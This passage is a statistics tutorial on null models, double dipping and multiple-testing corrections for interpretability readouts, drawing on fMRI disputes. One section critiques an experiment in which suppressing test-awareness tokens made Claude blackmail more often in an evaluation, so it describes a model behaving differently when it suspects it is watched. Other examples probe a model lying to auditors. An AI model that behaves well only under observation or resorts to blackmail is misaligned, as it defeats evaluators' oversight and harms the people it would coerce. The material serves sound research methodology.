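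Random layers may also create some of the apparent structure. Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise and structured data through a small random network, and the outputs from the noise looked almost as sparse as those from the structured data. They leave open which effect explains their results on language models.

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas trained only the embedding layers and left the rest of the network at its random starting values. The resulting models could perform tasks such as modular arithmetic and recalling paired items. Random layers therefore supply a rich set of functions, some of which a flexible probe might find. The result doesn't show that a random copy of a language model can do arithmetic, because Zhong and Andreas fitted the embeddings to those particular random layers.

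Beating a random network is therefore meaningful, but failing to beat one doesn't show that the information is absent or unused. BERT may well use the sentiment of individual words, even if a random network preserves enough information about those words for a probe to do equally well. To find out whether BERT uses it, researchers have to change the relevant part of the activation and see whether the output changes.

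Beating every random network also does not establish that an explanation is right. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a tiny model that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. With B switched off, A alone reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly, and B does the same with A switched off. "The model works through A" and "the model works through B" therefore both fit the data, and comparing the model with any number of random copies cannot distinguish them. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 does help, because the output becomes 1, which contradicts the explanation that uses only B.

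## Double dipping in brain imaging and in lens and probe studies

The nulls described so far assume that researchers chose what to test without seeing the results. But researchers often look through many readouts, pick a striking one, and test it as if it were the only one they had seen. Brain researchers call this double dipping, or circular analysis. It can make pure noise look like a strong effect, even against a null that preserves the geometry perfectly.

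### The best of a thousand noise variables

A small simulation shows how this happens. It assigns each of 20 prompts a random number, called the prompt's deceptiveness. It then generates 1,000 features whose values are also random, correlates each with deceptiveness, and keeps the feature with the strongest correlation, positive or negative.

The selected feature typically has a correlation of about 0.7 and, by the standard test, a p-value of about 0.0007. This correlation comes entirely from the selection. Nothing connects the feature to the scores, so its correlation on 20 new prompts averages zero.

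Selection also exaggerates real effects. Suppose a feature has a true correlation of 0.3, and researchers report only results with p below 0.001. With 20 prompts, a correlation has to reach 0.68 to pass, so any reported value for this feature will be more than twice the true one. With 200 prompts, the cut-off is 0.23, the feature passes about 85% of the time, and the average reported value is only about 0.32.

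### The dispute over brain and personality

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, questioned a series of very strong correlations between brain activity and personality or emotion. In one study of 13 people, distress at social rejection correlated at 0.88 with activity in one brain region. Noise in either measurement weakens a correlation:

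expected r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability is roughly how well repeated measurements agree. Vul and colleagues estimated it at about 0.8 for questionnaires and 0.7 for fMRI. With those reliabilities, even a perfect relationship should give a correlation of only about 0.75, but many published correlations were higher.

They found 55 articles with such correlations and asked the authors how they had computed them. They received replies about 53 of the articles. In 28 of these, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the personality measure, selected the voxels with strong correlations, and reported the correlation for those voxels from the same data. Most of the implausibly high values came from these 28 articles.

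Vul and colleagues repeated the procedure on pure noise, with 10 simulated people and 10,000 voxels, and got very high correlations. Averaging the selected voxels raises the correlation further, because each one correlates with the personality score at about 0.7 or more and the rest of its variation is unrelated noise that largely cancels. The average of a hundred such voxels correlates almost perfectly with the score.

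Selection can also create a difference between groups. One study reported that activity in the insula, a brain region, correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. But the researchers had picked the location for its strong correlation in men, which inflated only the men's figure. An interpretability researcher could make the same mistake by picking the layer where a probe works best in one model and then reporting that the probe fails at that layer in another.

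In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues surveyed 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 papers (42%), and another 20 did not give enough detail to tell. Some distortions may be small or may not affect the main claim, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that all these papers were wrong.

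In their own demonstration, they used all the data to choose voxels that responded differently between any two experimental conditions, and then split the data into a training half and a test half. A simple classifier identified both the type of object people were viewing and the task they were doing with over 90% accuracy. It did equally well when random numbers replaced the real data. When they chose the voxels without using the test half, accuracy on the real data fell to about 75% for the objects and to chance for the task. A researcher who picks neurons or autoencoder features using a whole dataset, and then splits it to train and test a probe, makes the same error.

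### Detecting an effect and measuring it

The critics of Vul and colleagues mostly accepted that the reported correlations were too high, but disagreed about what this implied. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager, in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), argued that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid, single-step way to find regions related to a trait, and that plotting the data from those regions afterwards only describes what the search found.

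Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.’s (2009) ‘‘Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies’’*, distinguished detecting an effect from estimating its size. If researchers correct properly for the number of voxels they test, there is at most a 5% chance that any voxel without a real effect passes. The noise simulation then has little bearing on whether an effect exists. But the correlation in the surviving voxels is the largest of many values, so it shouldn't be compared with a correlation measured at one location chosen in advance.

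They also pointed out that the 0.75 limit applies to the correlation in the whole population. With 25 people, a sample correlation can easily be 0.2 higher by chance. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but blamed small samples and strict thresholds more than non-independent analysis. The example with 20 and 200 prompts illustrates this point.

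The defence depends on the correction working. Vul and colleagues doubted that it always did, especially for methods based on cluster size, and Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson later showed that some of those methods produced far too many false positives. Even after a properly corrected search, further tests on the same data can be biased. In another simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues made a region respond equally to conditions A and B but not to D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with a proper correction, and then compared A with B in the same data. The second comparison was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs, because voxels whose noise favoured A were more likely to be included in the region.

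Five researchers from different sides, including Vul and Nichols, later answered the same questions in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues). All five said that circular estimates of effect size are biased, but they disagreed about whether to publish them. Vul and Kriegeskorte said no, while Nichols would allow it if the paper labelled the estimates as circular and had detected the effect by a valid method. Nichols added that the bias shrinks towards zero as the true effect grows.

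The same distinction applies to a lens. Someone who searches every layer for "fake" and corrects for the search can validly conclude that "fake" is raised at some layer, but the score at the best layer still overestimates how strongly it is raised.

### Known facts presented as discoveries

A result that comes from selecting noise usually disappears when someone repeats the study. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes another kind of circular analysis, whose results do replicate. Researchers test a new idea against a weak null that leaves out something already known, and that known fact produces the result.

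In Rubinov's example, a duck photographed throwing its head back looks rather like a skvader, a mythical winged hare. A test that compares the skvader hypothesis with a random image will strongly favour the skvader. Repeating the test with more photographs of the same pose won't help, because it still doesn't include a duck as an alternative. The remedy is to generate data that match everything already known but are otherwise random, and to check whether the new feature still stands out against them.

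Rubinov estimates that the problem has affected more than 3,000 network neuroscience studies over a decade. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that this is more than half of the field's papers. The estimate is less certain than the 2009 survey counts because people can disagree about which known facts a study should have included.

Geometry-preserving nulls follow the same principle. Suppose someone finds that readouts from a layer of GPT-2 small contain far more glitch tokens than uniform chance predicts, and concludes that the layer stores rare words. The finding would replicate on any number of new prompts. But glitch tokens have some of the longest vectors in that model, so they would often appear near the top even if the layer did not store rare words. Avoiding this mistake requires a null that accounts for vector length, because new data only guard against selected noise.

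### Where selection enters a readout

A lens study involves at least six choices that can depend on the results.

| Choice | How it can favour the claim | A way to settle it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Report the layer where the expected word ranks highest | Fix a range of layers using other prompts |
| Position | Quote the token where a striking word appears | Always read the same position, such as the end of the user's message |
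| Prompt | Show the prompts with the clearest readouts | Report every prompt, or a random sample |
| Top-k cut-off | Count the top 25 because the word came 19th | Use one cut-off throughout, or the rank itself |
| Word category | Add "sham" to the category after seeing it in a readout | Write the word list before running the lens |
| Theme | Name the theme after reading the list | Ask someone who hasn't seen the prompt to name it |

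Any one of these choices can cause a sizeable bias. Suppose a probe has learned nothing, and researchers test it on 50 examples at each of 25 layers. Its true accuracy is 50% at every layer, but if the layers' errors were independent, the best layer's measured accuracy would average about 64%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real bias is smaller. If the 25 layers behaved like five independent ones, the average would be about 58%.

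Choosing prompts by their scores before fine-tuning can create an apparent change. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* gives the example of researchers who group neurons by their activity before a treatment. The low group's activity then tends to rise and the high group's to fall, even if the treatment does nothing, because the extreme values were partly noise. If researchers pick the prompts on which "fake" scored lowest before fine-tuning, its score on them will tend to rise afterwards for the same reason.

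*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows both flexibility in analysis choices and some good ways to handle it. Gurnee and colleagues used the top 5, 10, 20 or 25 tokens in different experiments, and they call their choice of where the model's "workspace" layers end "somewhat post-hoc". But in the experiment with lists of words, they repeated the analysis with other cut-offs and got similar results. To look for words such as "fake" and "secretly" in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, they read the lens at three kinds of position and reported all three, not only the one with the strongest signal.

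Gurnee and colleagues also addressed selection in an experiment on avoiding a word. A sentence implied a concept such as France, and Claude had to name a different country. They kept only the 63 items on which Claude nearly always succeeded, so almost any disturbance could only worsen its performance. Removing the lens vector for the implied concept in the early workspace layers made failures about five times as common. As a control, they made an equally large change using another concept from the same category, and this had a much smaller effect. The selection applied equally to both conditions, so it can't explain the difference between them.

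Readers who name the theme are harder to control for because they rarely record the themes they considered and tend to generalise from a few examples. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) checked an attention head in Pythia-160M that earlier work had labelled a "previous-token" head. On 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may have suited the original task, but it was a poor general description of the head.

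### Decoding the difference between two sets of prompts

A popular way to find a direction for a concept is to average the activations on two sets of prompts and subtract:

d = average of set A − average of set B

Researchers then apply a lens to d and read the words. Suppose the model lies to a bank's auditors in 50 conversations in set A and honestly answers 50 questions about gardening in set B. The readout might contain "audit", "loan", "fraud" and "invoice". Honest conversations about auditing might produce the same list, so the word "fraud" doesn't show that d is a deception direction.

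The difference contains everything that distinguishes the two sets:

d = topic difference + deception difference + other differences + noise

Suppose a token's score has a standard deviation of 1 point across the prompts in each set. With 50 prompts per set, the difference between the two sets' mean scores has a standard error of √(2/50), or 0.2. If the banking topic raises "audit" by 2 points and lying raises "lie" by 0.5, "audit" will almost always rank above "lie".

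New prompts from the same two sets don't solve this, because they have the same topics and yield the same words. This is Rubinov's problem rather than ordinary overfitting. Shuffling the labels "lie" and "honest" among the 100 prompts doesn't solve it either, because shuffling also mixes the topics, so "audit" looks highly significant against that null.

A better design includes equal numbers of lies and honest answers about each subject, so that the topic cancels. Another option is to compute d separately for banking and gardening and look for words that appear in both lists. Reading out the difference between honest banking and honest gardening conversations also helps. If "fraud" is just as prominent in that readout, its appearance in d is not evidence of deception.

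The readout can still reflect the wording of the prompts. If every prompt in set A tells the model to lie, "lie" may appear because the prompt mentions it. Deleting the prompt's own words from the readout isn't enough, because related words such as "deceive" have similar vectors and can appear for the same reason. A scenario that gives the model a reason to lie without mentioning lying would be a better test.

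Testing how well d separates the two sets adds a separate problem if researchers use the prompts that produced d. If the activations are pure noise with no difference between the sets, the gap between the two averages along d, measured in standard deviations, is about

√(2 × effective dimension / n)

where n is the number of prompts in each set. With 50 prompts per set and noise spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the sets are about 13 standard deviations apart, and d separates them perfectly. With an effective dimension of 50, the gap is about 1.4 standard deviations, which still gives an accuracy of about 76%. On new prompts, accuracy falls to 50% in both cases. Held-out prompts therefore solve this problem completely, but they don't solve the topic problem at all.

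A difference vector can still be useful when its readout is weak evidence. Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, minus the average for 100 other concepts. Finding the concept's name in the readout would be unsurprising, because the prompt contains it. They split each vector into a part made of a few lens vectors and a remainder, then used each part to swap one concept for another. At equal strength, the lens part brought the new concept into Claude's top five answers in 59% of trials and the remainder in 5%. Both parts came from prompts that named the concept, so the naming can't explain the gap.

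### Tokens chosen and removed on the same prompts

Gurnee and colleagues' experiment on removing signs of test awareness is a less clear-cut case. They searched the top 20 lens tokens across the layers and positions of six blackmail prompts for those that unambiguously showed that Claude recognised the scenario as artificial. They found 28, including "fake", "fictional", "benchmark" and several variants of "simulation". They then removed the corresponding lens vectors while Claude responded to the same six prompts, 30 times each. Explicit remarks about being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180.

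Gurnee and colleagues chose the tokens by their rank and meaning, not by how much removing them increased blackmail. Their selection therefore differs from the double dipping in the brain studies, though it looks similar. If removing these vectors had no effect on blackmail, choosing them from the readouts wouldn't make blackmail more common. The result would have been circular in the usual sense if they had removed many sets of tokens and reported the set that produced the most blackmail.

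The selection still affects how far the result generalises. The tokens were prominent on these six prompts, so removing them probably takes away more of Claude's test awareness here than it would elsewhere. In another scenario, Claude might represent its suspicion with "puzzle" or "roleplay", which aren't on the list. The drop to 3% therefore probably overstates the effect in new scenarios.

The evidence is also limited because the 360 runs come from only six prompts. A test that randomly swaps the two conditions within each prompt can't give a one-sided p-value below 1/64, or about 0.016, even if blackmail increased on all six. If all 360 runs were independent, a split of 13 to 0 would have a one-sided p-value of about 0.0001.

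Some of the drop in explicit remarks, from 71% to 3%, could also be a loss of vocabulary rather than a loss of awareness. Lens vectors are built from their effect on the model's output, so removing the vectors for "fictional", "scenario" and "testing" makes Claude less likely to write those words. Removing the vectors only while Claude reads the prompt would help separate the two explanations. The rise in blackmail is harder to explain as a loss of vocabulary.

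Two changes would remove most of the remaining doubt. Researchers could choose the tokens on five prompts, test them on the sixth, and repeat this for each prompt. A test on a different kind of scenario would be even better, since all six prompts are versions of the blackmail evaluation. Researchers also need the size-matched control suggested earlier, with 28 unrelated words from the same top-20 readouts, such as words about email or office life. Random tokens from the whole vocabulary would be too weak, because most are barely active on these prompts and removing them would change little.

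Gurnee and colleagues also found a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to both hoax science articles and the blackmail prompt. Suppressing it reduced explicit recognition of the test from 28 of 50 runs to 10 of 50, which supports the conclusion about awareness. This evidence doesn't depend entirely on the list of 28 tokens, because the feature came from an autoencoder rather than from that list.

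A similar question arises with Gurnee and colleagues' honesty training, which taught Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when asked and reduced its dishonesty on two benchmarks. On each benchmark, they found the tokens whose lens activity had risen most, selected those related to ethics and reflection, and removed the vectors for those tokens. On one benchmark, this raised the trained model's dishonesty score from 0.07 to 0.22, while the original model's score stayed at 0.25.

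The original model is a useful control but not an evenly matched one, because the tokens were chosen for becoming more active after training, and removing them therefore changes the trained model more than the original. Gurnee and colleagues could reduce the dependence on selection without collecting new data. They could remove the 63 tokens chosen on the second benchmark when testing on the first, and the 176 chosen on the first when testing on the second.

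### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to choose everything on one set of prompts and test it on another. Vul and colleagues recommended this for brain scans, along with choosing regions without regard to the trait under study. But if researchers with 100 prompts keep 50 for the test, their margin of error grows by about 40%, and they may choose a worse layer because they have fewer prompts to choose with.

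Cross-fitting uses the data more efficiently. Researchers divide the prompts into, say, five groups, choose the layer and words using four of them, and test those choices on the fifth. They repeat this until every group has been the test group, then average the results. This takes five times as much analysis. Each round may also choose a different layer, so the average measures how well the whole procedure works rather than how well layer 23 works. The five rounds share most of the data used for selection, so treating their results as independent can make the margin of error too small.

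Selective inference keeps all the data for both steps and corrects the p-value for the selection. Suppose researchers test a token only if its standardised score z exceeds 2. The correct p-value is then

P(Z > z) / P(Z > 2)

where Z follows a standard normal distribution. For z = 2.5, the ordinary p-value is 0.006, but the corrected one is 0.27, because more than a quarter of the scores that pass 2 by chance also pass 2.5. For z = 4, the corrected value is about 0.001. The method needs no extra prompts, but results that only just pass the selection lose nearly all their significance. It also requires an exact selection rule. Nobody can write a formula for "we looked through the readouts until something caught our eye".

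Blind labelling deals with that kind of selection. A judge sees the real list mixed with decoys from null vectors and tries to pick out the one about food, for example. If there are ten sets, each with one real list and four decoys, a judge who guesses picks the real list twice on average, and six or more times about 0.6% of the time. If the theme isn't known in advance, one person can name a theme for each of ten lists without seeing the prompts, and another can match the themes to the prompts. Random matching gets one right on average, and four or more right about 2% of the time.

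The decoys have to be realistic. If they come from isotropic noise, a judge may recognise the real lists by their hub tokens without understanding any theme. Realistic decoys and human judges take time to arrange. Using language models as judges is easier, but they may not be blind. Haklay and colleagues found evidence that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised the published findings for at least one task it was asked to investigate, and that it could guess others from superficial clues.

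A written analysis plan takes very little effort, and it should name the layers, positions, prompts, cut-off, word list and null before anyone looks at the test data. The forum commenter who compared a Jacobian lens with word counts wrote such a plan, so it was clear when the lens missed its target. A plan makes it harder to follow up surprises, because researchers have to report them as exploratory and test them again on new prompts. It also doesn't help if researchers write it after reading the relevant readouts, or if they choose a bad null.

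### Splits that leave the two halves connected

Held-out data only help if the chance patterns in one half don't recur in the other. In the joint paper by both sides of the brain-imaging dispute, Nichols warned that splitting each person's scans into two halves doesn't give two independent datasets for conclusions about people in general. Whatever is peculiar to a person affects both halves. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) discusses the broader mistake of treating related measurements as independent. In one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, 12% of papers made this mistake, and Lazic suspected that another 36% did too.

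Tokens from one document have the same problem. In a variant of the example with 1,000 noise features, the 20 random deceptiveness scores belong to documents, and each document provides 50 tokens. Half of each feature's variance comes from differences between documents, and half from differences between tokens in the same document. A researcher puts 25 tokens from every document into the selection half and the other 25 into the test half.

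A feature's document averages in the two halves then have a correlation of about 0.96. The best of the 1,000 features correlates with deceptiveness at about 0.7 in the selection half, as before, and at about 0.67 in the test half. The result appears to replicate very well on 500 held-out tokens, but it is pure noise, and the correlation averages zero on 20 new documents.

Near-duplicate prompts behave the same way. In the earlier example of 20 scenarios with 50 rewordings each, a random split puts versions of nearly every scenario in both halves, and a probe can succeed by detecting the scenario. The split has to keep all versions of a scenario together. This leaves 20 units to divide instead of 1,000, which makes the results much less precise, but treating the rewordings as independent would overstate the precision. Prompts that one language model wrote from the same template may also need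 to stay together, even if their subjects differ.

The claim determines how far apart the two halves have to be. Lindquist noted in the joint paper that splitting one person's data is enough for a conclusion about that person. Similarly, if an auditor only wants to know whether "fraud" keeps appearing in one transcript, a separate stretch of that transcript can serve as the test, provided it is far enough from the first that the scores don't carry over. To claim that the lens detects fraud in general, the auditor needs other transcripts.

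## Computing p-values over many layers and tokens, with a worked analysis

A dead salmon became the standard warning in brain imaging against running thousands of tests without correcting for their number. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put the salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels for a difference in signal between the photograph and rest periods, and kept clusters of at least three voxels with p-values below 0.001. Sixteen voxels passed, several of them inside the brain cavity.

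With that many tests, about eight voxels should fall below 0.001 by chance. Once Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained significant, even when they relaxed the error limit from 5% to 25%. In their full paper, they distinguish this multiple-testing problem from double dipping. They also found that 74% of the relevant 2008 articles in the journal *NeuroImage* used a correction, but only 9 of 42 presentations at one conference poster session did.

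Applying a lens to 48 layers at 100 positions with GPT-2's vocabulary gives about 241 million scores. If each had its own p-value, roughly 240,000 would fall below 0.001 by chance.

### From null draws to a p-value

Suppose a researcher makes B null draws and finds that b of them have a statistic at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

If the null hypothesis is true, the real result is one more draw, equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. The formula therefore adds one to both the numerator and the denominator to count the real result among the draws. Méloux and colleagues use this formula to compare probes with randomised models.

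Many researchers use b/B instead, which makes p slightly too small. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show how much this matters. With 20 draws, b/B is at most 0.05 when b is 0 or 1, which happens in 2 of 21 cases under the null, so a test at the 5% level has a false-positive rate of 9.5%. More draws shrink this error for a single test, but it remains serious across many tests. If researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will have a p-value of zero even if none has an effect. Multiplying the p-values by the number of tests can't remove these false positives, because any multiple of zero is zero. If researchers tested every token in GPT-2's vocabulary with 1,000 shuffles each, about 50 tokens would get a p-value of zero under the null.

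The formula also limits how small p can be, so the 20 random copies of BERT couldn't give a p-value below 0.048. This is barely low enough for one test, and far too high after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests.

| Number of tests | Threshold for each test | Draws needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 12 layers | 0.0042 | 239 |
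| 500 combinations of layer and position | 0.0001 | 9,999 |
| 50,257 tokens | 0.000001 | About a million |

With only 20 copies, no layer of BERT could pass a Bonferroni correction over its 12 layers, however well the probe on that layer did.

Published p-values often equal this limit. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) tested probes on five kinds of representation with 200 shuffles each. All five had the smallest possible p-value, 1/201 or 0.00498, so the equal values don't show that the evidence is equally strong for all five. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared the effect of removing a direction with the effects of removing 500 random ones, so its smallest possible p-value was 0.002. It then corrected eight tests with Holm's procedure, which multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, the next by seven and so on. No corrected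 value could be lower than 0.016, and all of them were at most 0.02, so the results were about as strong as 500 draws allow.

Estimating very small p-values takes a lot of computing. *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2016) compares several shortcuts, such as fitting a smooth curve to the tail of the null distribution. In their study of gene categories, Fulcher and colleagues used a simpler version, fitting a normal distribution because their 40,000 null samples per category couldn't give a p-value below 0.000025. They recommend a full permutation test for any specific analysis. This advice applies strongly to readouts, because their scores are usually low and occasionally very high. Such scores have a longer tail than a normal distribution, so the fitted p-values would be too small.

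Even above the limit, p varies from one set of draws to another. A p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.02 with 99 draws and 0.002 with 9,999.

The formula needs an extra condition when researchers shuffle real data instead of drawing new vectors from a known distribution. According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014), the allowed rearrangements should form a group, meaning that undoing one, or doing two in a row, gives another allowed rearrangement. All shuffles of a set of labels form a group, as do all rotations and all swaps within pairs.

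"Balanced" shuffles do not give valid p-values. Suppose there are 20 deceptive prompts and 20 honest ones, and a researcher allows only shuffles in which each new group contains ten of each. This removes any real difference between the two sets from the null draws, but it also removes any difference that arose by chance. As a result, the null distribution is too narrow and p is too small.

### Comparing the best result with other best results

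The max-statistic correction accounts for a search by repeating the same search under the null. For a search over a grid in which each cell is a layer-position pair, it works as follows.

1. Compute the statistic in every cell of the real data.
2. Make a null draw of the whole grid, recompute every cell, and record only the largest value.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are B largest values.
4. For each real cell, count how many of the B largest values equal or exceed it, and use the count as b in the formula above.

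This works because, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* points out, a set of tests contains a false positive if and only if its largest statistic passes the threshold. If the largest null value passes only 5% of the time, the chance of one or more false positives anywhere in the grid, called the family-wise error rate, is 5%. Winkler and colleagues explain that the same null distribution gives a corrected p-value for every cell, not only the best one.

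The correction is milder when tests overlap. If 48 layers give nearly identical readouts, the largest of 48 null values is hardly larger than a single one, so the test loses almost no power. Bonferroni would still divide the threshold by 48. The number of draws needed doesn't grow with the number of cells, because the researcher compares the best observed value with the best value from each of B null draws. In principle 19 draws are enough for a 5% test of 500 cells, though 999 would be much less noisy.

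Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, applied the method to the attention heads of Mistral-7B. The prompts described 169 demographic groups, such as Democrats in a particular age range. Robbani measured how far apart the groups' vectors were at each head and correlated these distances with how differently the groups answer real opinion surveys. Robbani then shuffled the group labels, recomputed the correlation at all 1,024 heads and kept the highest each time. The 95th percentile of these maximums was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type of group. For some types of group, then, a correlation of 0.4 at the best head would not be significant at the 5% level, though it would look impressive if only one head had been tested.

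The best real heads passed the corrected test for all six types of group. The weakest result was for combinations of race and religion, where the best head had a correlation of 0.45 and a corrected p-value of 0.0155. When Robbani chose the head on some of the data and scored it on the rest, the correlation fell to between 0.21 and 0.32, which is the better estimate of the pattern's strength.

Every null draw has to repeat the whole search, including choices that seem minor. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) looked for attention heads in Gemma 4 31B that matter both for copying words in English text and for tasks without language, such as copying strings of bits. Four heads critical for the bit tasks also ranked among the top 38 of 192 heads on the English measure. If the ranks were random, the probability of this would be 0.0013. Bektursun then shuffled the scores 10,000 times, selecting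 the best of three attention measures and three cut-offs for each shuffle. The p-value rose to 0.013.

The larger value still doesn't account for the choice to leave out a fifth head. Five heads were among the two most critical for at least one task, and the fifth ranked only 114th on the English measure. Bektursun reports a p-value of 0.006 for four successes out of five, before correcting for the search. Repeating the search with all five heads would raise it to about 0.05, if the three measures are independent. This is a strict correction, because Bektursun had fixed the cut-off of 38 in advance. Keeping that cut-off and correcting only for the choice among three measures would give about 0.017.

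Each null draw also has to apply the same rearrangement to every cell. In another experiment, Robbani swapped activations between demographic groups, using 12 pairs of groups with 20 questions each, and measured the effect at all 32 layers. Questions within a pair aren't independent because they share the same two groups, so the test flipped the sign of the effect for whole pairs rather than for the 240 individual results. Each flip has to apply to all 32 layers together to preserve the resemblance between them.

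For the maximum to be fair, the statistic should vary by about the same amount in every cell. Suppose noise puts four fraud-related tokens in the top ten 5% of the time at layer 3, but only 0.01% of the time at layer 20. The largest null counts will mostly come from layer 3, and a very unusual result at layer 20 won't stand out. Researchers can fix this by dividing each score by the usual standard deviation for its cell, or by converting each cell's result to a p-value and recording the smallest one. Winkler and colleagues warn that the second method can lose power, because p-values from a limited number of draws can take only so many values and often tie.

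The count of tests has to include everything the researchers tried. *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA* makes this point for brain studies that test several measurements as well as many locations. For readouts, the equivalents are alternative lenses, word lists and cut-offs. Leaving tests out of the count can make a result look much stronger than it is. *Statistical isotropy of the universe and the look-elsewhere effect* (Guth and Namjoo, 2026) examines a claim about the cosmic microwave background that combined four unusual findings into a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁸. If the four had been picked from ten independent tests, the effective p-value would be about 0.001, and with 27 tests it would be about 0.02.

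The simplest way to avoid the correction is to run only one test. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on a benchmark, combines its results into one statistic that it specified in advance, so it needs no correction across layers.

### Accepting some false discoveries

Controlling the family-wise error rate makes sense when a single false positive would have serious consequences, for example when an auditor reports that a model was representing the concept of fraud. It is too strict for listing candidates to investigate. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes a search through 32,000 autoencoder features for those related to sentiment. Testing each at the 5% level would give about 1,600 false positives if none were related, but insisting on no false positives could exclude most of the features that are related.

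The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With M tests, researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k / M

and accept the k smallest. Suppose five of 12 layers have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni accepts two layers, since its threshold is 0.0042. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four, because 0.015 is below 0.05 × 4/12, or 0.0167. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) gives an equivalent version that adjusts each p-value:

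q₍ᵢ₎ = the smallest value of p₍ⱼ₎ × M / j over all j ≥ i

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) used the procedure to compare content words with function words at every layer of several models, with 1,000 shuffles per layer. The procedure suits claims about which layers show a difference, since one wrongly included layer in a long list does little harm.

The number of errors the procedure permits depends on the data. *Voxel-Based Dose–Toxicity Modeling for Predicting Post-Radiotherapy Toxicity* illustrates the procedure with 1,000 tests "under the null" that produce about 200 detections, of which roughly ten are false. These numbers make sense only if about 190 of the effects are real. If none were real, every detection would be false, and the procedure would normally detect nothing at least 95% of the time, which is why it also found no activity in the dead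 salmon.

Applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to tokens at a 5% false discovery rate has two difficulties. First, related tokens pass or fail together, so the share of false discoveries may be zero in most studies and very high in a few, even if it averages 5%. Counting spelling variants as one result reduces this problem. Second, the procedure requires many draws from the null. With 50,000 tokens, accepting ten requires p-values of 0.00001 or less, which takes at least 99,999 draws. With 999 draws, either at least 1,000 tokens pass together or none do.

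### A worked case

In this invented example, an auditor applies a lens to a model processing expense claims. The model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor has already defined a category of 100 fraud-related tokens. In the readout at one layer and position, four of the top ten tokens belong to the category.

The auditor first shuffles the category labels among all the tokens. A random set of 100 tokens would have 0.02 members in the top ten on average, and the probability of four or more is

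Σₖ₌₄¹⁰ C(100, k) × C(49,900, 10 − k) / C(50,000, 10) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This calculation treats "fraud", "frauds" and "fraudulent" as unrelated, although their token vectors are probably similar.

Next, the auditor keeps the category and token vectors fixed and replaces the activation with random vectors that have the layer's mean and covariance. Of 9,999 such vectors, 60 put at least four fraud tokens in the top ten. The p-value is 61/10,000, or 0.0061, about two million times the p-value from shuffled labels.

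A change of this size also occurs with real data. Fulcher and colleagues compared gene activity in the mouse cortex with the density of oligodendrocytes, cells that insulate nerve fibres. For the category of genes involved in aerobic respiration, the p-value was 5 × 10⁻⁷ when they assigned genes to the category at random. It rose to 0.01 when they compared the real density map with random maps, and to 0.06 when the random maps were also spatially smooth.

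A p-value of 0.0061 would be fairly strong evidence if the auditor had looked at only one readout. But the auditor had looked through 10 layers at 50 positions, or 500 cells. If every cell had the same null rate and the cells were independent, about three of them would contain such a list by chance. The probability of finding at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0061)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Neighbouring cells resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower. If the 500 cells behaved like 50 independent ones, it would be 26%. To avoid guessing, the auditor can run the same search on unrelated prompts and record the highest count in each grid. Real prompts are better than separate random vectors for each cell because they preserve the resemblance between cells. Suppose 419 of 999 unrelated prompts have at least one cell with four or more fraud tokens. The corrected p-value is then 420/1,000, or 0.42.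 The list is a reasonable lead to follow up, but it is very weak evidence.

If the auditor had also chosen fraud from 20 possible topics after seeing the readout, they would have to pick the best of the same 20 topics in each null search, which would raise the corrected p-value further.

The auditor therefore fixes the layer, position, word list and cut-off of four tokens, and tests them on new prompts. The test pairs each of 40 expense claims that show signs of fraud with a control claim that has similar wording and amounts but nothing suspicious. The readout is positive for 14 of the 40 suspicious claims and 3 of the 40 controls.

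| | Control positive | Control negative |
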